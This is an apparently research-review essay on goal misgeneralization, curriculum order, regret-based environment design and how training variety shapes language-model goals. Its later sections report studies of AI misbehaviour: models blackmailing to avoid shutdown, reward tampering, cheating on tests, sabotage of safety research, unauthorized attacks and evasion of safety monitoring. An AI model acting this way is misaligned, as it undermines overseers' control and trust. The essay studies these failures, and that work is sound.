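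This result is in a sense unsurprising, because an editor that puts the cheese somewhere new every time is itself a source of distinguishing levels. The designer still supplies the necessary variety, but through the editor instead of the level generator. The practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to identify the spurious goal or decide how often to break it. The designer only has to let the editor change every feature that might matter, and the algorithm finds which changes hurt the agent.

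The designer can still leave out a feature, such as the colour of the yellow line, and low regret throughout the search would then be falsely reassuring.

### When the worst levels cannot be improved

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a curriculum can get stuck when this happens.

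Their example combines ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so the best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew the answer would get 1, so the regret is 1, and training can't reduce it. In ordinary mazes the agent can improve, but the regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that always seeks the highest regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

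When Beukman and colleagues gave PLR⊥ exact regret values, it trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did badly in ordinary mazes. In another of their games, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The rewards were ten times larger when the agent could not see which lever was correct, and PLR⊥ trained it almost entirely on those levels. The agent then failed when it was shown the correct lever and only had to pull it.

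The T-mazes could hide a spurious goal in the same way. A mouse that ignored the cheese in ordinary mazes would have a regret of up to 0.9 there, compared with 1 in the T-mazes, so the adversary would choose the T-mazes over the mazes that expose this goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of Theorem 2 for such environments, with a weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon+g$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The gap $g$ is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable in deployment. If deployment consisted of ordinary mazes that some policy could master, $g$ would be 1, and any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

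Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which repeats the search in stages. It first finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the chosen levels, removes the levels that the agent can't tell apart from them, and searches for the highest regret among the rest. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched PLR⊥ when the answer was hidden and performed perfectly when it was visible. However, the algorithm requires information about which situations can arise in which levels, which may be impractical outside small games.

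Beukman and colleagues built their environments to show the problem, and they note that it has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as estimates of regret improve and environments become more complex. The problem also did not arise in the three maze games, because the mouse sees the whole maze.

### When selection distorts the odds

Hidden information causes a different problem when the agent needs to know how common each kind of level is. Suppose that cheese lies behind one of two closed doors, on the left in 90% of mazes and on the right in 10%. The best policy is always to go left. But this policy has high regret whenever the cheese is on the right, so a regret-based curriculum will select those mazes until the cheese seems equally likely to be behind either door. An agent that adapted to this curriculum would choose at random and succeed 50% of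 the time instead of 90%.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* addresses this distortion. According to Beukman and colleagues, its method still lets the curriculum choose the levels, but trains the agent on fictitious transitions in which the hidden facts follow their true frequencies. In the example, the agent would practise in the selected mazes as if the cheese were on the left 90% of the time. The method assumes that the curriculum and the real world cover the same possibilities, but Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-seeking adversary may drop some of them.

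If the agent can see the cheese, this distortion doesn't harm its final policy. A mouse that looks for the cheese in each maze doesn't need to know how often the cheese is in the corner, so a curriculum can over-represent the unusual mazes to any degree. The distortion becomes a problem when the agent can't observe the feature that separates the two goals and has to guess it.

### Better estimates, and what they are tested on

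Poor estimates of regret are a more immediate problem, and they also occur outside Keys and Chests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimators on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles, using 2,500 levels spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One estimator, which compares the best return so far with the critic's predictions, rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other, positive value loss, gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered, so much of the training went into levels where it had little left to learn. The researchers suspect that the critic predicted poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Regret itself worked well in settings where they could compute it exactly.

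Positive value loss might be especially bad at exposing spurious goals, because it counts only outcomes better than the critic predicted. If a mouse runs to an empty corner where the critic predicted a reward, the outcome is worse than predicted and adds nothing to the score. The max-latest estimator avoids this fault because it doesn't use the critic.

As an alternative, Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. If it solves a level with probability $p$, they define the level's learnability as

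$$p\,(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Their method repeatedly tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It did better than PLR⊥ and ACCEL in all four of their environments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach as a defence against goal misgeneralization. The formula suggests that it could help or fail, depending on how often the mouse still succeeds in unusual mazes. If the mouse finds the cheese in 5% of plays in an unusual maze, the learnability is about 0.048, nearly five times that of an ordinary maze it solves 99% of the time. But if the corner habit is so strong that the mouse never finds the cheese, learnability is zero and the method ignores the maze, although the maze's true regret is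 close to 1.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) introduce a regret estimator called maximised negative advantage in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They report that it identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimators, and that combining it with their new level generator helps more in larger environments. Its name suggests that it measures outcomes that are worse than expected, such as a mouse reaching an empty corner. The reported gains are in overall performance, so it is an open question whether the estimator would expose a spurious goal.

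### Whether training gets there

Even with perfect estimates, the guarantees hold only if training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes. Beukman and colleagues point out that an equilibrium always exists in a finite game, but nothing ensures that two networks trained against each other will find it. The agent and the curriculum can keep reacting to each other's changes. The results from the maze games are consistent with this concern, since most of the adaptive methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for methods with better convergence properties and cite Monette and colleagues (2025) as a step in that direction.

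They also argue that the defence could improve along with the systems it is meant for, because choosing levels that expose an agent's weaknesses is a skill, and more capable AI systems should be better at it. They did not test this. The argument also requires the adversary's ability to find or build revealing levels to keep up with the agent's ability to do well in the familiar ones.

A better curriculum may still not search for the right kind of level. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange levels in a graph in which each step leads to a harder level, for example by adding an obstacle. Their algorithm first explores many random paths, moving on from a level once the agent's average return is high enough, and then uses estimated regret to focus on regions the agent has not mastered. They report better robustness and generalization than earlier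 methods in mazes and a walking task. But if every step only added walls to a maze with cheese in the corner, a mouse that sought the corner rather than the cheese could master the entire graph.

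## Does the order in which tasks are learned change the goal?

Two training runs can use the same levels in different orders. If the coin moves in 2% of CoinRun levels, a designer could spread those levels throughout training, put them at the start or save them for the end. The agent might not learn the same goal each time, even though the share of distinguishing levels would be the same.

### Easy examples first

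Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave ordered training its current name. They trace the idea back at least to 1993, when Elman taught a network a simple grammar by "starting small". In their definition, each stage of a curriculum draws examples $z$ from a reweighted version of the final training distribution $P$:

$$Q_\lambda(z)\;\propto\;W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

Here $\lambda$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and $W_\lambda(z)$ is the weight given to example $z$, between 0 and 1. An example's weight can never fall during training, every weight is 1 at the end, and the variety of the examples (measured by entropy) must keep rising. The learner therefore starts on a narrow set of easy examples and finishes on the full distribution.

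In one experiment, a network learned to sort pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. An easy training set had only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best on new pictures when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes on the easy set before switching to the harder one. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing more pictures.

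Bengio and colleagues suggested two reasons why curriculum learning might help, neither of which has to do with choosing between goals. A learner wastes less time on examples it isn't ready for, and the easy examples may steer training towards solutions that generalize better.

More recent work also measures success at the final task. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents that trained on an ordered series of six environments reached a 100% success rate. When the series of six was random, the average success rate never exceeded 63%. But an agent with a spurious goal also achieves a high success rate in training.

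Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) prove in *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* that, under mild conditions, an ideal curriculum does not change the best solution to the training problem. This is reassuring only if there is one best solution. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end are both best solutions.

Under the 2009 definition, a standard curriculum for CoinRun would begin with levels where the coin is always at the end and later add levels where it could be anywhere, because the first kind are less varied and probably easier. This order gives the agent time to learn to run to the right before any level penalizes it for doing so. The reverse order would not count as a curriculum, because the variety of levels would fall.

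### Training on one object and then another

The most direct evidence on order comes from Brown and Young, whose agents learned to reach coloured shapes in small random mazes. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its object and lost 0.1 on every other step. Twelve agents each trained for 3 million steps on one object, a cross, plus, diamond or ring coloured black, red or blue. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second object, either red or black. With the original twelve, that made 108 agents.

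Every agent was tested in mazes with two objects to see which one it reached first. There were 24 objects, some with a new colour or one of two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, using three-quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This figure also covers 190 extra agents from a later part of the study.)

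Agents usually kept what they learned in the first stage through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it a reward for 3 million steps. But the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agent was never penalized for going to a blue diamond. The result therefore shows that a goal can survive later training that neither rewards nor penalizes it, which is weaker than showing that it can survive a penalty.

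When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that had learned to reach one red object and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The training curves suggest that an agent has little pressure to learn about crosses if going to anything red already earns the reward. Rewards usually dropped when the object changed and then recovered quickly, but with some pairs they did not drop at all, because the agent already went to objects with one of the new object's features.

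When two objects shared a feature, the agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came second than if it came first. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the objects had nothing in common.

### A model of how values build up

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. Let $\phi$ list an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ sets how easily the agent learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. The probability that the agent goes to the object, rather than ending the episode with nothing, is

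$$p=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}.$$

Simulated training on an object raises the objective

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term favours reaching the object. The second favours uncertainty, with a strength set by $\tau$, and keeps the value from growing without limit. The two balance when $v=1/\tau$. Starting from $w_0$, training therefore ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

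In words, training finds how far the object's current value falls short of $1/\tau$ and spreads the shortfall over the object's features.

Suppose, for example, that the agent learns every feature equally easily and confuses none of them, that all values start at zero, and that $1/\tau=2$. Training on a red diamond raises the values of red and diamond to 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 1 because it is red. This is 1 short of $1/\tau$, so red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5. The table compares this with other ways of training.

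| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switching between the two until the values settle | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its full value because the second stage never changes it, while the cross gets half the value it would have had if the red cross had been learned alone. Reversing the order swaps the two values. If the first object had been a blue diamond, it would have shared no features with the red cross, and all four features would have ended at 1 in either order. Alternating between the two stages removes the advantage of coming first.

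The real agents learned some features more easily than others. With the matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to the shape as to the colour.

The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of cases. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, and one that ignored everything before the last stage was right in 77.3%. So an agent's earlier training mattered a good deal, but the order of the stages added little on average across all the pairs of objects. The study is clearly limited, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, tested one type of network and used at most two stages. They also moved the reward to a new object between stages, whereas in CoinRun the reward is always for the coin.

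### How an early feature starves a later one

Something similar happens in image classifiers, where it is known as gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory. Classifiers usually train on a loss that, with two possible labels, has the form $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for each example, where $m$ measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. The pressure to increase $m$ further is

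$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.007 when $m=5$. Once a network can classify an example confidently from one feature, that example has almost no influence on what it learns next. Any other feature in the example then stays unlearned, however informative it is.

Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and training links them. In a small example, they also show that a network ignored the vertical position of data points altogether after some points were moved slightly so that horizontal position alone could barely separate the two classes. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies helped.

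In a harder experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. With ordinary training, the network classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly. Adding a penalty on overconfident outputs raised this to 68.4%, although the researchers tuned the penalty using the test pictures. With the penalty, the network still learned the colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that learning a shortcut does less harm than failing to learn anything else.

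They did not study the order of examples, so any conclusion about curricula is an inference. If the easy tasks all share a shortcut, the agent can master it before meeting a task where it fails. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss, but the pressure to learn more should fade in much the same way, because the advantage shrinks towards zero once the agent reliably gets the reward. The agent would then learn little about the intended goal from later tasks that the shortcut also solves, even if those tasks contain everything it needs to learn that goal.

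Later tasks where the shortcut fails produce large errors, which bring back the pressure on the agent to change. An easy-first curriculum is therefore most dangerous when its hard tasks are hard for an unrelated reason, such as more enemies or longer levels, and the shortcut still works in them.

Easy tasks may share a shortcut. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) trained a text classifier on data that included biased examples, which contain a word that usually goes with one label. It placed these examples first, last or in random order, and the loss fell faster on them in all three orders. A curriculum that ranked examples by how quickly a network learns them would therefore tend to put the biased ones first. The comparison covered only the training loss, so it does not show which order left the classifier relying least on the shortcut.

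Recent theoretical work supports this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network on a task where the correct answer depends on a combination of inputs and the shortcut is a simple linear pattern. The shortcut competes with the real feature and eventually suppresses it.

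### Whether later training undoes an early habit

Designers often can't choose what comes first, because they start from a network that someone else has trained. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested what such a network carries over. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large image collection and trained a classifier on the collection. They then trained it further on other pictures, none of which had the square. Adding the square to a test picture still made the classifier more likely to misclassify it. The effect was weaker but still present when the second stage could change the whole network instead of just its last layer.

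In a linear classifier, each training example changes the weights only in the direction of that example's own inputs. If no example in the second stage contains the yellow square, no update changes the weight on it. The update rule in Brown and Young's model has the same form, which is why the diamond kept its value there.

Salman and colleagues then put the square on random pictures from every class in the second stage, so it no longer predicted the class. Training the whole network on these pictures removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) likewise found that classifiers inherited biases from earlier training, but that fairly small changes to the later data could correct them, often with little loss of performance.

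This means that designers can often reverse an early mistake, provided that later training includes cases where the habit fails and can change the whole network. Other training would leave the habit in place. The same problem arises with shortcuts that language models learn early in training. The evidence comes from classifiers, though, which have an advantage over agents because they receive the correct label for every picture. An agent has to happen to try the better behaviour before training can reinforce it.

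### When the more common strategy pulls ahead

If two strategies earn exactly the same reward, an agent's starting point can determine which one it learns. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy agent that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Whichever of those two the agent is more likely to choose at the start eventually dominates.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the general result. Suppose an agent follows strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$ and earns $r_i$ on average when it does, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward overall. Training raises the strategy's score, which determines its probability, at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The second factor is how much better than average the strategy is, and the first is how often the agent tries it. For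 two strategies that tie for the highest reward $r^*$, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)\,(r^*-\bar r).$$

If the first strategy starts out more likely, the right-hand side stays positive as long as the agent still sometimes fails, so the lead keeps growing.

For example, suppose a new CoinRun agent runs right in 6% of its attempts, heads for the coin in 4%, and earns nothing in the rest. If the coin is always at the end, both strategies earn a reward of 1, but in the model the gap between them still widens. When the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, it runs right in about 73.5% and heads for the coin in 16.5%. At 99% success, the figures are about 91.5% and 7.5%.

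Chance can give one action the lead over another. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of attempts, agents that were equally likely to take either of the two best actions at the start ended up favouring different ones. The results varied more with smaller samples and larger updates.

An early lead is permanent only if the competing strategies earn exactly the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that every strategy earning less than the best eventually dies out in this model. Geodesic gives the example of an AI system that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, or cheat and get the reward every time. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the system first learns to solve the tasks, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. The same rule helps the designer in CoinRun, because even a few levels with the coin elsewhere make seeking the coin a better strategy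 than running right. An early lead for running right can then only delay the agent from learning to seek the coin.

Geodesic stresses that a toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues tested part of the idea on a small language model. They first trained it to answer in one of two roles: "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. This confirms that training can select one existing strategy over another, but it doesn't test what happens when two strategies earn equal reward, because Bob earned no reward on the training questions.

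The same dynamics may appear in a more ordinary training run. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems it could rarely solve. When its few early successes were concentrated on a handful of problems, ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed towards those problems. Exposing the model to a wider range of successes delayed or prevented the collapse.

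### From flattery to tampering

The best-known curriculum that taught a bad tendency comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which trained language models on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. In the first tasks, a model could score well by telling users what they wanted to hear. The tendency to exploit flawed rewards carried over to more serious tasks, and models sometimes tampered with their own reward.

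In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) included this kind of result in a review of 19 studies. They note that the tampering was rare but persisted despite standard countermeasures, and that nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The rewards were also wrong from the start, so this failure differs from the one in CoinRun. The experiment shows a tendency spreading from easy tasks to serious ones, but isolating the effect of order would require training on the same tasks in a different order.

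Later work has made the starting point look more important. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) gave language models tasks where they could pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned to cheat when just 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. The toy model would predict this for a strategy that starts out rare but earns more reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight environments and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often they exploited flaws in a task's scoring. Neither result depends on a curriculum designed to lead from mild to serious cheating.

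### Three schedules for CoinRun

Suppose a designer has 200 million training steps and can use 4 million of them, or 2%, on levels with randomly placed coins. Those levels could come first, last or throughout training. No published experiment appears to compare the three schedules, so predictions must draw on different kinds of evidence.

Only the mixture has been tested directly. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels, which greatly reduced the failure. An agent trained on a mixture may still start with the wrong goal, as the mouse in the open grid did, but the unusual levels appear throughout training, so they can correct the habit whenever it forms.

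Experiments suggest that if fixed coins came first, the first 196 million steps would almost certainly produce a skilled agent that runs right. The effect of the last 4 million is less certain. The work on classifiers suggests that they would weaken the habit, since random coins contradict it directly. *CoinRun* provides the closest evidence from the game itself. It reports that an agent trained with fixed coins, then given another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for an agent without the extra training. That is a large change for so little training, but the extra stage did not use the game's real reward. Instead, a proprietary algorithm proposed two possible reward functions, and a person picked the right one. The experiment also did not compare schedules. Correcting the habit late would probably be harder in the cheese maze,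 where a mouse that runs to the corner rarely comes across cheese elsewhere.

The outcome is hardest to predict when the agent trains on randomly placed coins first. Four million steps may be too few for it to become competent, let alone to settle on the coin as its goal. If it does settle on the coin, and all the coins then move to the right-hand end, seeking the coin still earns the full reward. The agent therefore has little left to learn from, and the blocking that Brown and Young observed would now protect the intended goal. In the toy model, too, the strategy in the lead should stay there.

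The trade-off between regret and complexity that Elliott and colleagues describe suggests the opposite. Once the coins are fixed in place, running right has no more regret than seeking the coin and is probably simpler, so an idealized learner would go back to running right. An agent in real training might never switch, because switching would at no point bring it more reward.

A designer could settle this by training an agent on levels with randomly placed coins until it reliably seeks them, switching to levels where the coin's position is fixed, and testing it at intervals on levels where the coin has moved. In practice, a regret-based curriculum would reduce the risk if it kept sampling levels with randomly placed coins, because it would return to those levels as soon as the agent began to miss the coins.

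## Does varied training shape the goals of language models?

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes learned everything from their training levels, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. It is then trained on conversations, programming tasks and simulated office work. The same problem can arise there, because a model rewarded for good behaviour in some kinds of situation may not behave well in others.

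### What varies when a language model trains

A language model first learns to predict text in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations to teach it to respond as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a prompt, writes an answer or takes a series of actions, and receives a score. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, much as it does for an agent in a maze.

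The grader is whatever produces the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is usually a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When a result can be checked, such as whether code passes tests, the grader can be an ordinary program. It can also be a language model that compares the answer with a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes one view of how these methods conflict. On this view, feedback on conversations teaches a model what is good or bad, while automatic grading teaches it to complete the task, sometimes at the expense of what it learned from the feedback.

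For a language model, an environment is a task together with its prompt, its grader and any tools the model can use. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, call environments central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

A designer can vary the subject, the tools, the grader, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or the setting, from a chat with a person to an agent working alone on a computer. *Broadening the training set for alignment* sorts these options into two groups: the types of decision a model faces and the contexts in which it faces them. The counterpart of a distinguishing level is a prompt on which the unwanted behaviour scores clearly lower than the intended one.

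### Safety training that covered only conversation

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models took seriously harmful actions. For example, a model working as an email agent might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic traced the problem in its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats in which they had no tools.

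The researchers considered three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour. The safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other skills might have caused it, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They now favour the third. On this account, a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI another name. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if such training had caused it.

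To test the effect of variety, the team trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixtures of environments. The basic environments already covered many topics, but most contained only a harmful request or an attempt to get round the model's safeguards, with a short system prompt or none. In the varied versions, the team kept the user's message the same but added tool descriptions and used longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

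Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, an effect that Kutasov and colleagues call "small but significant". The model had no chance to practise using tools safely, so it must have learned something else. The original training covered many topics but never included tools. One plausible reading is that the absence of tools had become a cue for careful behaviour, as the right-hand end of the level was a cue for the coin.

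The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked equally well despite being very different from the test. It contained 3 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike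 the test.

The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the advice examples, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Varied situations were therefore not enough, and the examples also had to show clearly what the model should learn. Other Anthropic researchers address the same problem with "model spec midtraining". They suggest that examples of good behaviour leave open which principle the model should take from them, so they add an earlier stage of training on varied documents that explain the principles.

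### A small share of varied scenarios

OpenAI tried something similar with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The researchers used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one, an operator wants to update the software of 620 working robots just to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids the risky update or limits it to a few robots. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

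These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data. A second model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

Two further experiments tested transfer between domains. In one, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and declined significantly on one. Its score on a test of whether it would cheat at impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. In the other experiment, the researchers left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on evaluations in health and mental health.

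The most informative comparison used the same varied conversations with a different reward. When the grader rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. With the original reward, it improved significantly on seven. The varied conversations had no measurable benefit unless the reward distinguished the intended behaviour from the alternatives. Similarly, moving the platforms in CoinRun does not help if the coin stays in the same place.

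The experiments show less about how much variety is necessary. Training on health conversations alone produced broad gains, so transfer didn't require all 12 domains. Comparing one domain with 12 would require the same evaluations and the same amount of training data for both models, but their published averages cover different sets of evaluations.

Refusals explain only part of the gain. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

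Another possibility is that the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement was not confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups measured different things, so the gap is only a hint that the model behaved better where a test was easier to recognize.

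None of this shows what the model was pursuing. A model would score well on these evaluations if it had come to value honesty, but also if it had learned which answers graders tend to favour, or had good habits with no common aim. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that some evaluations probably depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training, which they regard as part of their hypothesis.

They also tried to push the model into bad behaviour, which is a somewhat better test of how firmly a tendency is established. On five health evaluations, a prompt asking for poor medical guidance lowered the other model's average score by 0.251 and this model's by only 0.119. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both about equally. They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, and its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been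 through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

### When the environments reward cheating

In both companies' experiments, the graders were meant to reward the right behaviour. Many training environments have flaws that allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

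According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model factual information about reward hacks and then trained it in environments where those hacks worked. The model reliably learned to exploit them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. This spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up this work outside a company's own training environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

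*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team found that misbehaviour remained in some contexts after safety training with RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues found much the same gap in Claude 4's safety training, although the bad behaviour in MacDiarmid's model came from flawed environments rather than from pretraining.

In August 2026, a larger experiment at Anthropic had a different result. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments with known flaws, to imitate a training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent reward hacking. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and then went well beyond the tricks it had practised. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked systems outside the permitted area to obtain the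 answers. The model before this training never made an unauthorized attack in these tests. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to evade safety monitoring.

But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten adds that the model refused harmful requests from an ordinary user, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that its answer would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

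Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in a reply to *RL creates split personas*, describes the training data as a large and diverse set of real reward hacks. According to the report, the model was unusually attentive to graders and evaluations but did not seem aware of its tendency to cheat. That makes the problem hard to detect by asking the model about itself. Qi and colleagues also say that ordinary alignment evaluations would barely reveal it.

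The 80 environments differed in their tasks and flaws, so no single trick would have worked in all of them, but in each one the model could raise its score by cheating. Cheating correspondingly spread across graded tasks, including some unlike those in training. However, Qi and colleagues compared the model with an earlier version of itself, so their result doesn't show whether training on 80 flawed environments spreads cheating further than training on eight.

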